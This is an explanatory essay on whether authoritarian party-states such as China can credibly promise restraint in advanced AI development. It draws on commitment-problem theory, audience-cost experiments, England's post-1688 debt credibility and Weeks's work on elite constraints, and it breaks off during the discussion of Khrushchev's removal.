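# Can authoritarian party-states make credible commitments? Ruling parties, legislatures and China's promises of AI restraint

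## What makes a promise credible, and how China's party-state is organized

A credible commitment is a promise that others can reasonably expect its maker to keep, even after breaking it has become tempting. Within a country, courts provide much of the reason to expect this. A bank lends partly because a judge can make the borrower repay. Governments dealing with one another have no such judge, so a treaty partner has to ask what else would make a government keep its word. The usual answer is the threat of punishment, either at home by voters, legislators or powerful officials, or from abroad by other governments.

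Political scientists disagree about how much a promise's credibility depends on the type of government making it. Many hold that democracies make more credible promises because voters can remove a leader who breaks one. Others reply that most dictators also answer to someone, usually the senior officials and military officers whose support keeps them in office. The dispute matters in practice for China, a party-state in which one ruling party directs the government, the army and the courts. China is also one of the two leading developers of artificial intelligence. Any international agreement to limit the most powerful AI systems would rest in part on a Chinese promise, and the other signatories would have to judge how credible that promise was.

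### The commitment problem

A promise that suits a state today may not suit it later, when it has more to gain by breaking it. If the other side can foresee this, it won't believe the promise, and a bargain that would have benefited both never happens. Political scientists call this the commitment problem.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon illustrates the commitment problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to kill the other by stealth, but would rather live in peace than risk death in a gunfight. Without a sheriff, though, neither can assure the other that he will not shoot him in the back. The prospect of future dealings leads people to keep many bargains, but it doesn't help here because a dead man cannot retaliate. The distrust comes entirely from their situation, since neither misreads the other's character.

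Shifting power creates the same difficulty between states. Suppose a state is weak now but expects to be strong in ten years. It would gladly promise not to press its neighbour later, because the promise might stop the neighbour from attacking while it still has the upper hand. But both sides know the promise would be worthless once the rising state dominates, as Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains. Fearon gives the example of Russia before 1914. Russian leaders might have liked to promise not to push so hard in the Balkans that they endangered Austria-Hungary. But a stronger Russia could have pushed harder at little risk and would have been tempted to do so whatever its earlier intentions, so the deal was not worth proposing. Fearon claims only that fear of a stronger Russia made Berlin more willing to risk a world war, not that it caused the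 First World War by itself.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out how large a shift in power has to be before bargaining fails. Two states divide something of value, period after period. Either can fight at any time to lock in a share, but fighting destroys a fraction d of the value. The state that is strong now will hold off only if the other can promise it at least as much as war would bring. The rising state, however, can credibly promise only what it will still be willing to hand over once it is stronger. For very patient states, war is certain when

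Δ × (1 − d) > d

where Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning. If war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, the threshold is 0.25. A rise from 40 to 60 percent leaves room for a deal, and a rise from 40 to 70 percent does not.

The speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size. Powell examines a related case, in which states bargain over territory that is itself a source of military strength. If small concessions change the balance of power only slightly, the two sides keep adjusting the terms and never fight. The process breaks down only if the balance shifts suddenly. Democracies have commitment problems too. Powell observes that such problems are not confined to relations between states, and lists the inability of one Congress to bind the next among their sources.

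### When a state keeps its word

A rough condition helps to keep the pieces apart. It is a simplification made for this text, not a result from the literature. A state keeps its promise when

p_d × D + p_f × F ≥ G

G is the gain from breaking the promise, D is the penalty at home, and F is the penalty from abroad. p_d is the probability that the domestic audience learns of the breach and acts on it, and p_f is the same probability for the foreign audience. The table applies the condition to four imaginary cases, with G = 10 and F = 8 in every case. All the numbers are invented.

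| Case | Penalty at home (p_d × D) | Penalty abroad (p_f × F) | Total | Result when G = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 0.6 × 12 = 7.2 | 0.5 × 8 = 4.0 | 11.2 | Keeps its word |
| Party-state with strong elites | 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 | 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 | 9.6 | Breaks it |
| The same party-state, with inspections | 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 | 0.5 × 8 = 4.0 | 11.2 | Keeps its word |
| Party-state that one man dominates, with certain detection abroad | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 1.0 × 8 = 8.0 | 8.9 | Breaks it |

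Voters in the democracy punish a breach severely, but they often fail to notice one when the agreement is technical. Senior officials in the party-state nearly always know about a breach, since some of them have to carry it out, but they punish it less severely. With these numbers the two effects cancel, and the expected penalty at home is 7.2 in both countries. The democracy keeps its word only because foreigners are more likely to catch it cheating, since a free press and open legislative hearings make secrets harder to keep. With inspections, the party-state is just as likely to be caught, so it keeps its word too.

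In the last row, nobody at home can punish the leader, so D falls to 1, and even perfect detection leaves the total short of 10. Foreign governments would have to close the gap by raising the penalty itself from 8 to at least 9.1.

The condition predicts whether a state will keep its promise, but for others to believe the promise in advance, they must also be able to see D. If foreign governments wrongly think one man dominates the party-state with strong elites and inspections, they will put D at 1 instead of 8, calculate a total of 4.9, and reject a promise that the state would have kept. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If they wrongly think a dictator has strong and watchful colleagues, they will rely on his promise as though the total were 11.2 when it is 4.9.

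Real decisions also unfold over time, which a single inequality cannot capture. The formal study *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* models disputes as a sequence, in which a country may accept a large domestic penalty for backing down today only if it expects the peace that follows to last. By the same reasoning, G should include all the gains a state expects from a breach, both immediate and later.

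### The penalty at home

Political scientists usually call D an audience cost, the penalty a leader suffers at home for failing to honour a public threat or promise. The modern version of the idea comes from Fearon (1994), *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, which models a crisis as a contest of endurance. At each moment a leader can attack, back down or escalate, and the penalty for backing down grows the longer the public confrontation lasts. A leader who expects to give way therefore does better to do so early, and one who stays in the confrontation gives the other side reason to think that he will fight. In the model, the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down. Fearon took democracies to be the clearest example of strong domestic audiences and concluded that they should signal their intentions more credibly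 than authoritarian states.

These costs are hard to measure from history because leaders who expect severe punishment for an empty threat avoid making one, so the largest costs rarely appear in the record. Tomz (2009) uses survey experiments instead in *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs*. In one, 1,127 American adults read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. Half read that the president stayed out, and the other half read that the president threatened to use force and then did nothing. The invasion succeeded in both versions, but 49 percent disapproved of the president who made the empty threat, compared with 33 percent for the one who stayed out, an audience cost of 16 percentage points.

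This reaction can influence leaders only if they expect it. In 2006, Tomz and three students put nearly the same story to members of the British House of Commons. Of those who read about the empty threat, 59 percent thought most voters would disapprove, compared with 15 percent of those who read that the prime minister stayed out. The team then asked whether a democratic leader or a dictator would be more likely to lose power after backing down. The democratic leader was the choice of 46 percent and the dictator of 32 percent, while 22 percent saw no difference. The team interviewed only 75 politicians, so this 14-point gap could be due to chance.

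The reasons some members gave for choosing the dictator are more informative than the percentages. A dictator cannot easily share the blame. He often depends on an image of strength, so a retreat invites challengers. And losing office may cost him his life, whereas a defeated prime minister can retire. Some of these are reasons to think that D can be very large in a dictatorship, but they don't show how likely anyone is to impose it.

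### Threats and promises of restraint

Nearly all of this work concerns threats, which are undertakings to do something, usually harmful, unless the other side complies. A promise of restraint is an undertaking not to do something. Branislav Slantchev's lecture notes *Credible Commitments* point out that a threat burdens its maker when it fails to influence the opponent, because the maker must then carry it out, while a promise burdens its maker when it succeeds. A state that promises restraint must keep giving something up for as long as the agreement holds.

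Breaking a promise of restraint is also easier to hide than failing to carry out a threat. A leader who threatens to send troops and then sends none cannot hide the fact, but a government that has promised not to build something may build it in secret, and other states may learn of it late or never. Promises of restraint therefore depend more on detection than threats do.

*Backing Out or Backing In* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015) tests whether a domestic audience would punish a leader for breaking a promise of restraint. It opens with the example of Abraham Lincoln, who pledged in 1861 not to invade the Southern states and sent an army into Virginia within months. The experiment used 2,226 Americans recruited online in 2014, and the story they read again involved an invasion of a neighbouring country. Some respondents read that the president threatened force and did not use it, while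 others read that the president said the United States would stay out and then sent troops.

Both kinds of inconsistency lowered approval of the president. Among people who read that no troops went, 51 percent approved of a president who had said from the start that none would go, and 29 percent approved of one who had threatened to send them, a difference of 22 points. Among people who read that troops did go, 53 percent approved of a president who had threatened to send them, and 41 percent approved of one who had promised to stay out, a difference of 12 points. Breaking the promise of restraint therefore lowered approval roughly half as much as making an empty threat. Levy and colleagues suggest that people may hear "we will stay out" as "we will stay out for now", in which case a later reversal hardly counts as a breach.

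A good excuse also removed most of the penalty. When respondents read that the president had received new information and that military experts agreed with the change of course, approval of the president who broke the promise rose from 41 to 51 percent. That was statistically indistinguishable from approval of the president who had threatened force and followed through. A government that had promised to hold back a technology could easily find such an excuse, because it could cite intelligence about a rival's secret programme that few citizens could check.

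Even the 12 points may be too high. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs* (2022) repeated the experiment in the summer of 2021 and again found a penalty for the empty threat but none for breaking the promise to stay out. It suggests that either scholars have overrated consistency or its importance varies with time and context. Either way, the evidence that publics punish broken promises of restraint is much thinner than the evidence on threats, and it concerns sending troops abroad, not building technology.

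Part of the explanation may be that people care about what a government does as well as whether it keeps its word. Chaudoin (2014), in *Promises or Policies*, stresses that audiences have strong preferences over policies, regardless of past commitments. An audience that disliked a promise from the start has little reason to object when the government breaks it. This applies to generals and party officials as much as to voters. If the senior figures around a leader wanted the forbidden weapon all along, D may be close to zero for that promise, however much power they have over him.

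Audience costs help with information problems, where a leader means what he says and needs a way to show it. In *Audience Costs, Information, and Credible Commitment Problems*, Moon and Souva (2016) argue that theory gives no reason to expect audience costs to matter where the obstacle is a commitment problem. A rising state's promise can fail even if the state is sincere today and everyone knows it, because of what the state will want later. This is a good reason not to assume that results about threats also apply to promises. But punishment at home, D in the condition above, still counts if the people who would impose it are still in place, and still object, when the gain has grown.

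### Three kinds of dictatorship

Whether such people exist depends on how a dictatorship works internally. The political scientist Barbara Geddes developed the most widely used classification, which sorts regimes by who controls policy, appointments and the security services.

In a single-party regime, such as the Soviet Union after Stalin, a party has some influence over policy, controls most access to political power and government jobs, and runs functioning local organizations. In a military regime, such as Argentina under the junta of 1976 to 1983, an officer or retired officer governs with the military establishment's support, and senior officers have some routine way to influence policy and appointments. In a personalist regime, of which Saddam Hussein's Iraq is the standard example, the leader personally controls the security apparatus, and high office depends on his favour.

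Officials in a single-party or military regime usually owe their careers to an organization that will outlive the leader, so they can imagine removing him and keeping their jobs. Officials in a personalist regime often fall with their patron, and his police may be listening when they complain to one another. In the invented numbers above, this is the difference between a D of 8 and a D of 1. In practice, the difference is one of degree. Geddes codes some regimes as hybrids, and a single-party regime can drift toward personal rule without changing its written rules. Even a strong elite will deter a breach only if its members disapprove of it, they can coordinate, and observers abroad believe they can act.

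### Who formally chooses whom in China

Formally, China is a single-party regime with two parallel hierarchies, one for the Chinese Communist Party and a subordinate one for the state. The party's top official is the general secretary. Xi Jinping has held that post since 2012, and since the same year he has chaired the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. He has also been state president since 2013, but that office carries little power of its own.

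| Body | Who formally chooses it | Whom it formally chooses or can remove |
|---|---|---|
| Party congress: about 2,300 delegates, meets every five years | Party organizations across the country and in the army | Elects the Central Committee |
| Central Committee: about 200 full members | The party congress | Elects the Politburo, its Standing Committee and the general secretary; picks the party's Central Military Commission; can strip its own members of party posts by a two-thirds vote |
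| Politburo (24 members in 2022) and its Standing Committee (seven) | The Central Committee | Lead the party between Central Committee meetings; the Politburo can discipline a Central Committee member in special cases, subject to the committee's later approval |
| Central Military Commission | The Central Committee chooses the party commission; the National People's Congress chooses a state commission that normally has the same members | Commands the armed forces and oversees senior military appointments |
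| National People's Congress (NPC), the legislature: nearly 3,000 deputies | Lower-level people's congresses and the armed forces | Elects and can remove the president and the chairman of the state military commission; approves and can remove the premier |
| NPC Standing Committee | The NPC | Passes most laws and ratifies important treaties; can replace ministers between NPC sessions |
| State Council, the cabinet under the premier | The NPC, on nominations from the president and the premier | Runs the ministries, including those that regulate AI |

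Two bodies in this chart could in principle punish the country's leader. The NPC could dismiss him as president, but he would keep his party posts. The Central Committee could do much more. The party constitution has no separate procedure for dismissing a general secretary mid-term, but he is a member of the Central Committee, so its two-thirds rule applies to him. A foreign government estimating D for China would therefore first ask whether the committee's 200 or so members could act against a leader who, in practice, had a large say in choosing them.

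### Why AI raises the gain from cheating

AI restraint means any limit a state accepts on developing advanced AI, deploying it or using it militarily. Some limits concern use. China and the United States, for example, have jointly affirmed that humans should control the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Other limits concern capability, and the commitment problem is most severe for these. A government might promise not to train any AI system with more than a fixed amount of computing power.

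When a government signs such a promise, a system just above the limit may be only slightly better than the systems it already has. A few years later, with better methods and faster chips, a single forbidden training run might produce a system that speeds up weapons design, cyber operations and further AI research, which would widen the government's lead. Restraint by the other signatories adds to the temptation, since a government that cheated would gain a larger lead over them. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, published on the online forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to this case and argues that commitment problems, more than uncertainty about strength and resolve, create a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one state approaches superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

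In the invented numbers, suppose that G rises from 10 to 12. The democracy and the party-state under inspection each expect to lose 11.2 by breaking their word, so both now break it. Raising p_f from 0.5 to 0.6 would increase that expected loss to 12, equal to G. Once G passes 15.2, even certain detection would not deter either of them. A large enough lead could also shrink F, because other governments may not dare to punish a state that has become much stronger than they are.

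Fearon mentions one way out. A rising state can benefit from giving away or limiting the sources of its new strength, since this may prevent an attack. European powers sometimes did this by letting rivals make compensating gains after one of them had won territory. The equivalent for AI would be to limit the means of cheating while G is still small, for instance by placing large computing centres under foreign monitoring before anyone can build the systems the agreement forbids. Powell's result on gradual change suggests adjusting such an agreement often and in small steps. That would work only as long as AI capability also grew in small steps, because a single training run that produced a large jump would leave no time for the next adjustment.

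## The case that democracies make stronger promises

For a long time, most observers thought democracies could not keep their promises. Alexis de Tocqueville, who wrote *Democracy in America* (1835), worried that frequent changes in leaders and public mood made them ill-suited to foreign policy, according to Rice University's *New Rice book*. In the 1990s, scholars came to agree that democracies were quite good at making durable commitments, according to *Allies can't rely on America like they used to*, an article on the political science website Good Authority. One reason was a 1996 article by Kurt Taylor Gaubatz, who found that alliances among democracies lasted longer on average than alliances that included other kinds of state.

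Those who think democracies make stronger promises mostly credit the division of power. A democratic leader who wants to break a promise often needs other people's consent, and others can remove him afterwards. The classic historical account concerns a king's debts.

### How Parliament made the English crown's debts believable

No court can make a king repay a loan, so lenders charge him more or refuse to lend. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, describe how a king can make his promise to repay believable, either by building a reputation for paying or by accepting rules that prevent him from defaulting. They argue that reputation alone seldom works for long, because kings fought expensive wars, and a king who may lose his throne this year cares little about whether he can borrow in ten years.

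Suppose, for example, that a king owes £300,000, and being able to borrow again is worth £50,000 a year to him, starting next year. If he values each year at 90 percent of the year before, his future borrowing is worth £450,000 today, so he repays. If a war threatens his throne and the 90 percent falls to 70, that borrowing is worth only about £117,000, so he defaults.

The Stuart kings, who came to the English throne in 1603, behaved much like this. In 1617 James I borrowed almost £100,000 in London for one year at 10 percent. When the year was up, he paid the interest, kept the principal and demanded a renewal, and the lenders waited until 1628 for their money. James also broke a promise of restraint. He put the hereditary title of baronet on sale for £1,095 and promised to sell only a fixed number, but he sold more, and by 1622 the price had fallen to £220. The courts offered little protection,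 since the Crown paid the judges and dismissed chief justices who ruled against it.

In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament's supporters removed James II and gave the throne to William and Mary on new terms. North and Weingast count five changes that mattered:

- Parliament agreed to provide enough tax revenue, which removed the Crown's main motive for seizing wealth.
- The Crown lost the power to change rules without Parliament, and it could no longer dismiss judges at will.
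- Parliament regained exclusive control over new taxes.
- Parliament gained a say in how the Crown spent money and the right to audit the accounts. It could also credibly threaten to depose a king who overstepped, having already removed two.
- The monarchy kept real power of its own, which limited Parliament's ability to behave as the Stuarts had.

The government also made it harder for itself to default on its lenders. It earmarked a new tax to pay the interest on each long-term loan, and from 1694 it borrowed through the new Bank of England. If the government had stopped paying interest, the Bank would have had to stop its own payments, and the government would have lost access to the rest of the loan.

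| Year | Government debt | Interest rate on new government loans around that date |
|---|---|---|
| 1688 | £1.0 million | 6 to 30 percent, for small short-term loans |
| 1695 | £8.4 million | 14 and 8 percent (two loans of March 1694) |
| 1697 | £16.7 million | 6.3 percent |
| 1720 | £54.0 million | 5 percent (1721) |
| 1730 | £51.4 million | 3 percent (1731) |

Between 1688 and 1697, the English government's debt rose from 2 or 3 percent of national income to about 40 percent. A borrower who wants far more money normally has to pay a higher interest rate, but the government's rate fell. North and Weingast conclude that lenders had come to see the government as a much safer risk.

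In the condition introduced earlier, regular taxes lowered G, the gain from a breach, and the removal of two kings raised D, the penalty at home. The condition has no term for a veto, which arguably mattered more. If a king needed Parliament's assent to change the terms of a loan, Parliament could stop him from defaulting rather than only punish him afterwards.

Few people could vote in 1688, so the English case shows the value of several independent veto holders more than the value of elections. The veto holders also represented the wealthy, including the Crown's creditors. But foreign governments have no seats in the US Congress, which would defend a promise to them only if its own members wanted the promise kept. The English government was still paying 14 percent interest five years after the Revolution, which suggests that lenders waited to see the new arrangements work before trusting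 them.

It is also unclear how far the argument applies to promises abroad. Conconi and Perroni, in *Do Credible Domestic Institutions Promote Credible International Agreements?*, model a government that must stay credible to both its own citizens and foreign partners. They find that the ability to commit at home does not necessarily help cooperation abroad and can make it harder to sustain, especially when a country's domestic policies strongly affect other countries. One explanation is that a government with strong institutions has less to lose if an international agreement collapses, because it can still run its own affairs well without one.

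### Voters, opposition parties and legislatures

In a modern democracy, the widest check on leaders is the vote. Dislike of inconsistency gives voters only a weak reason to punish a broken promise of restraint, but McGillivray and Smith (2000) describe a more practical one. If other states refuse to cooperate with a leader who has cheated, but resume cooperation once someone else takes office, voters can recover the benefits of cooperation by replacing the leader. A leader who expects this has a reason not to cheat. The same policy by other states deters leaders less where citizens cannot easily replace them.

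Leaders who fear such punishment should also be careful about what they promise. *Careful Commitments* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds 2015) applies this reasoning to the design of alliances from 1815 to 2003 and concludes that democracies do promise more cautiously. This is good evidence that democratic leaders take the penalty seriously. It also complicates any comparison of how well states keep their promises, because democracies may keep more of theirs partly by making easier ones.

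Voters can punish a government only for what they hear about. The political scientist Kenneth Schultz argues in *Democracy and Coercive Diplomacy* (2001) that opposition parties supply much of this information. An opposition party wants to win office, and it often knows enough about foreign policy to judge whether the government means what it says. It can gain by exposing a bluff, but it does better to agree when the government is serious and has public support. Foreign governments can watch both sides, so the opposition's support for a threat gives them a second, partly independent reason to believe it. Schultz found that states were less likely to resist threats from democracies, although Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser dispute that pattern in a reanalysis.

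Schultz's argument concerns threats, and it applies only partly to promises of restraint. An opposition party could gain by revealing a secret programme that broke an agreement, but only if voters wanted the agreement kept. If voters cared more about staying ahead of a rival, the opposition might keep quiet, or attack the government for keeping the agreement. The opposition might also not know about the programme, since a government would classify a forbidden AI project and brief few legislators about it.

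Legislatures can also help international cooperation, Lisa Martin argues in *Democratic Commitments* (2000), contrary to the common belief that they get in the way. A president who negotiates alone may reach a deal faster, but his partners then have to guess whether legislators will pass the laws and approve the money needed to carry it out. When legislators take part from early on, the bargaining shows what they will accept. Some deals fail at that stage, but those that survive are more likely to last. Part of Martin's evidence comes from the European Union. Governments whose parliaments had organized ways to influence European policy, as Denmark's did, were better at putting agreed European rules into national law.

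This is close to what happened in England after 1688. Parliament voted taxes to support each promise to repay, so the Crown could not keep its word without the legislature. A promise not to build something, however, may need very little money. Congress could make a breach harder by refusing to fund a forbidden government programme, but it would have to pass a law to stop a company spending its own capital on a forbidden system.

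Charles Lipson combines these arguments in *Reliable Partners* (2003). He argues that democracies rarely fight one another because they can settle disputes through agreements that both sides expect to last. Besides voters and constitutional procedures, he stresses openness and orderly succession. A foreign government can read the press, follow the debates and talk to the opposition before it signs anything, and the same openness later helps inspectors. When power changes hands, the constitution stays in force and the new government inherits its predecessor's obligations. The losing party expects to govern again, so it too has an interest in other countries trusting its country's promises. In a dictatorship, a coup or succession struggle can remove both the people who made a promise and the rules under which they made it.

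### Do democracies cooperate more readily?

If all of this is right, democracies should find it easier to cooperate, at least with each other. Leeds (1999), in *Domestic Political Institutions, Credible Commitments, and International Cooperation*, tests this with a formal model and the Conflict and Peace Data Bank, which records friendly and hostile acts between governments from 1948 to 1978, mostly from news reports. The unit of analysis is the pair of states, because a government's willingness to cooperate depends on the other government.

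Leaders in the model differ in how well they can commit, how well they can survive a failed policy, and how easily they can change course. Roughly, democratic leaders commit better, while autocrats find it easier to survive a failed policy and change course. Two democracies therefore cooperate well because each can rely on the other, and two autocracies do so because neither suffers much if the arrangement breaks down. Cooperation is harder between a democracy and an autocracy, because the democratic leader is more vulnerable to a failure and has to rely on a partner who is less able to commit. As the model predicts, pairs of democracies and pairs of autocracies cooperated more readily in the data than mixed pairs.

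This supports the claim that democracies commit more credibly, but it does not show that they cooperate more in general. It is also directly relevant to any agreement between the United States and China, which are a mixed pair. But the data come entirely from the Cold War, when many mixed pairs belonged to opposing blocs, so it is hard to fully separate the effect of regime type from that of the rivalry.

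### When elections bring in leaders who object

Elections punish leaders who break promises, but one objection is that they also make a country unreliable, because they can replace a leader who would have kept its promises. A president may honour an agreement for four years and then lose to a candidate who campaigned against it. The autocrat on the other side may outlast three American presidents.

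Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, tested this by examining when members of bilateral military alliances between 1919 and 2001 ended them before their scheduled date. They singled out changes of leader in which the new leader drew support from different groups in society, because such a leader has the strongest reason to want a different foreign policy. A conservative who replaces a socialist would usually count, while a prime minister who takes over from a colleague in the same party would not.

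Such a change was associated with early termination of alliances in autocracies but had no effect on its probability in democracies. This result answers the strongest form of the objection, since it covers the successors who should most want to repudiate the alliances they inherit. An earlier study of bilateral alliances formed between 1816 and 1989, *Terminating Alliances* (Leeds and Savun 2007), found that states tend to abandon alliances when the balance of power shifts or when they find a new ally. After accounting for such changes, democracies were less likely to leave in violation of the terms.

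In a 2023 interview published as *Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed*, Michaela Mattes gives two reasons why democracies' foreign policy tends to stay consistent when leaders change. Democratic leaders need the support of a large part of the population, so two successive leaders usually share many supporters even if they come from different parties. When Olaf Scholz replaced Angela Merkel as German chancellor in 2021, for example, his Social Democrats had already been part of the outgoing coalition. A democratic leader who wants to change policy also has to get the change past legislators, courts and officials. Donald Trump often attacked NATO during his first term, but Congress voted overwhelmingly to support it, and the United States stayed in. Congress also prevented him from lifting sanctions on Russia. But he did leave the Iran nuclear deal, which Congress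 had never approved.

The pattern extends beyond alliances, but not to trade. *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* (Leeds and Mattes 2022) examined alliances, votes in the United Nations General Assembly, economic sanctions and trade, using data on leaders from 1919 to 2018. When a leader with different supporters took office, democracies had more consistent policies than autocracies in the first three areas, but were just as changeable in trade. Mattes points out that trade is highly visible and creates clear winners and losers at home. A strict limit on AI would do the same, because it would hold back some of a country's most valuable companies, so the trade result may be a better guide to such a limit than the alliance result.

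Two further limits affect how much weight these studies can carry. They compare what happens after a change of coalition, and such changes may be much rarer in some autocracies than in democracies. A handover within one ruling party, such as China's in 2012, may not bring a new coalition to power at all. What a treaty partner wants to know is how likely the promise is to survive, which depends on both figures:

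chance of survival = (1 − c × r)^n

Here c is the chance that a leader with different supporters takes over in a given four-year term, r is the chance that such a leader repudiates the promise, and n is the number of terms. The formula leaves out breaches by the leader who made the promise. The figures below are invented and cover three terms.

| Promise | c | r | Chance of surviving 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|
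| Democracy, with the promise well protected by law | 0.5 | 0.1 | 86 percent |
| Autocracy with a stable ruling party | 0.1 | 0.8 | 78 percent |
| Democracy, with a promise that rests on the leader's signature | 0.5 | 0.8 | 22 percent |

With these numbers, the well-protected democratic promise is only slightly more durable than the autocratic one, and the unprotected democratic promise is far less durable than either. Democracies have an advantage only if their institutions keep r low.

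Political polarization may also be raising r. Mattes warns that if voters move to the extremes, leaders will no longer have many voters in the middle to compete for, and some may reverse a policy simply because the other side adopted it. Allies have noticed this risk. IGCC's *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners*, an essay from a University of California research institute, points out that the NATO members most exposed to Russia are the most sceptical that the alliance would defend them, although NATO is an alliance of democracies.

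How low r would be for an American promise on AI depends heavily on its legal form. The president can make an executive agreement without a vote in Congress, and the next president can end it just as easily. A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, which shows foreign governments that it has broad support. But the Constitution does not specify who may end a treaty, and presidents have claimed the power to withdraw alone, usually by giving the notice that the treaty requires. A statute is harder for one person to undo, because only another act of Congress can repeal it, although a president can enforce it half-heartedly or use any waivers it contains. On its own, however, a statute is not a promise to anyone abroad, so Congress could repeal a cap on the size of American companies' AI training runs without breaking its word to China. The strongest option would be a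 treaty together with a statute that implements it and forbids the president to withdraw without Congress. Congress passed a restriction of that kind for NATO in 2023, though a president might challenge it as unconstitutional. Even this combination would not bind a later Congress, because American courts apply a newer statute over an older treaty when the two conflict. It would also be the hardest to obtain, so a realistic comparison should not depend on China being offered it.

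### Constraints that leaders can raise or escape

The American example shows that a democratic leader has some choice over how tightly a promise binds him. Susan Hyde and Elizabeth Saunders develop a general account of this idea in *Recapturing Regime Type in International Relations* (2020), a review of recent research. Many scholars had begun to doubt that regime type mattered much, as a run of studies found that autocrats and democratic leaders often face similar constraints at home and behave similarly abroad. Hyde and Saunders respond with the idea of malleable constraints. A country's institutions set a default level of constraint on its leader, which is generally higher in a democracy, but leaders can move away from that default by exposing themselves to more punishment or shielding themselves from it.

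The invented numbers from the previous section show how much such moves could matter. The democracy there kept its promise because the penalties for breaking it totaled 11.2, slightly more than the gain of 10. If the president hid the breach well enough to halve the chance of punishment at home, from 0.6 to 0.3, the total would fall to 7.6 and he or she would break the promise. In the party-state that one man dominated, the total was 8.9, too low to stop him from breaking the promise. If he could raise the penalty at home from 1 to 2.3, perhaps by staking his standing with senior colleagues on the promise, the total would just pass 10.

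Autocrats can add constraints on themselves and democratic leaders can evade theirs, but Hyde and Saunders argue that the two are not equally easy, frequent or risky. They find it puzzling that autocrats do not constrain themselves more often, given how useful a believable promise can be. Part of the answer may be that such a constraint is hard to confine to one subject. Colleagues who can punish an autocrat over an arms agreement can also punish him over the economy or the succession. If he can take that power away from them, foreigners have little reason to believe his promise. A democratic leader already faces courts, legislators and journalists, and has to get around them each time, at the risk of being found out.

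On this account, democracies' promises are more credible than autocracies' only by degree, and the difference can shrink or even reverse for a particular promise. A foreign government that knew little else would still start with a lower estimate of the autocrat's credibility, and would raise it only on evidence about the people around him.

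## The case that ruling elites can punish an autocrat who breaks his word

Dictators lose power to their own colleagues more often than to popular uprisings. *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008), by the political scientist Jessica Weeks, builds on this fact and is the best-known reply to the view that democracies are more easily believed than other governments. Since Fearon's 1994 model, most researchers had assumed that democratic leaders face a greater penalty at home for an empty threat, although Fearon himself counted rival ministers and politburos among the audiences that can impose one. Weeks argued that researchers had gone wrong by averaging over dictatorships where senior officials can remove a leader who embarrasses the country and those where nobody can.

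### What it takes to punish a leader

In Weeks's account, a leader can stake his position on a threat if three conditions hold. Some group at home must be able and willing to act together against him. Its members must think it worse to threaten and back down than never to threaten at all. And foreign governments must be able to see that his position is at risk. Both voters and a politburo can meet these conditions.

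Weeks sees no reason why a politburo should mind a failed bluff less than voters do. A failed bluff makes the country's next threat harder to believe, and replacing the leader may repair the damage. The failure may also show that he is bad at his job. Even colleagues who wanted him to back down can therefore gain by removing him afterwards.

Foreign governments need to know only that those colleagues could act against the leader, not what they think about any particular policy. Between 1961 and 1963, *The Times* of London repeatedly reported that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was under pressure at home and might lose his job. Nobody could have written the same about North Korea's Kim Il Sung, who once purged 17 of the 26 members of his Politburo and gave high posts to his relatives. In new democracies, the problem is that even excellent rules for removing a leader are untested, so foreigners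 cannot tell whether anyone will follow them.

### Why the secret police matter so much

Dictatorships differ most in whether officials can act together. Weeks compares their position to a stag hunt, a standard problem in game theory. Two hunters can catch a stag only if both go after it, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Each would rather have half a stag than a rabbit, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing, so each needs to trust the other. Officials who want a new leader also need to trust each other, and one who acts alone may lose his life.

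Two hunters can solve the problem by talking because neither has any reason to lie, but officials do have a reason if someone might report the conversation. Praising the leader is safest, and when everyone does it, officials can't learn how many of their colleagues share their doubts.

A small calculation shows how much depends on who controls the police and appointments. Let w be what an official gets from joining a successful plot, x what he gets from joining a failed one, and q what he gets from keeping quiet. He should join only if the chance of success is greater than

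(q − x) / (w − x)

The numbers in the table are invented.

| Who controls the police and appointments | w | q | x | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The party leadership controls both | 10 | 6 | 0 | 60 percent |
| The leader controls appointments | 7 | 6 | 0 | 86 percent |
| The leader controls the police | 10 | 6 | −90 | 96 percent |
| The leader controls both | 7 | 6 | −90 | 99 percent |

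Suppose a plot needs ten people, and each thinks every one of the other nine is 95 percent likely to go through with it. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all nine do is about 63 percent. That is just enough to justify joining when the party leadership controls both the police and appointments, because a failed plotter loses only his job. If the leader controls the police and can have plotters shot, each of the other nine would have to be about 99.5 percent likely to go through with it.

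A leader's control of appointments lowers w, because officials who owe everything to him can expect to fall with him. Emperor Haile Selassie of Ethiopia picked many of his most trusted ministers from humble families, which had this effect and may have been meant to. Augusto Pinochet, Chile's military ruler, moved officials from post to post so that none could build a following. If w falls below q, an official should not join a plot even if it is sure to succeed. Under the Argentine junta, by contrast, officers rose through the military hierarchy, and no president could fill the regime with his own people. The junta removed three presidents in seven years.

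### The removal of Khrushchev

Weeks's fullest example is the Soviet Union before and after Stalin's death in 1953. Stalin used the secret police to arrest and kill officials as he saw fit. His successors put the police under collective control and left trials and sentences to civilian bodies that no single leader controlled.

In June 1957 most members of the Presidium, the Politburo's name at the time, tried to remove Khrushchev as party leader. He insisted that the decision belonged to the much larger Central Committee, which took his side. The losers survived. Vyacheslav Molotov became ambassador to Mongolia and Georgy Malenkov went to Kazakhstan to run a power station, so anyone considering a second attempt could see that failure no longer meant death.

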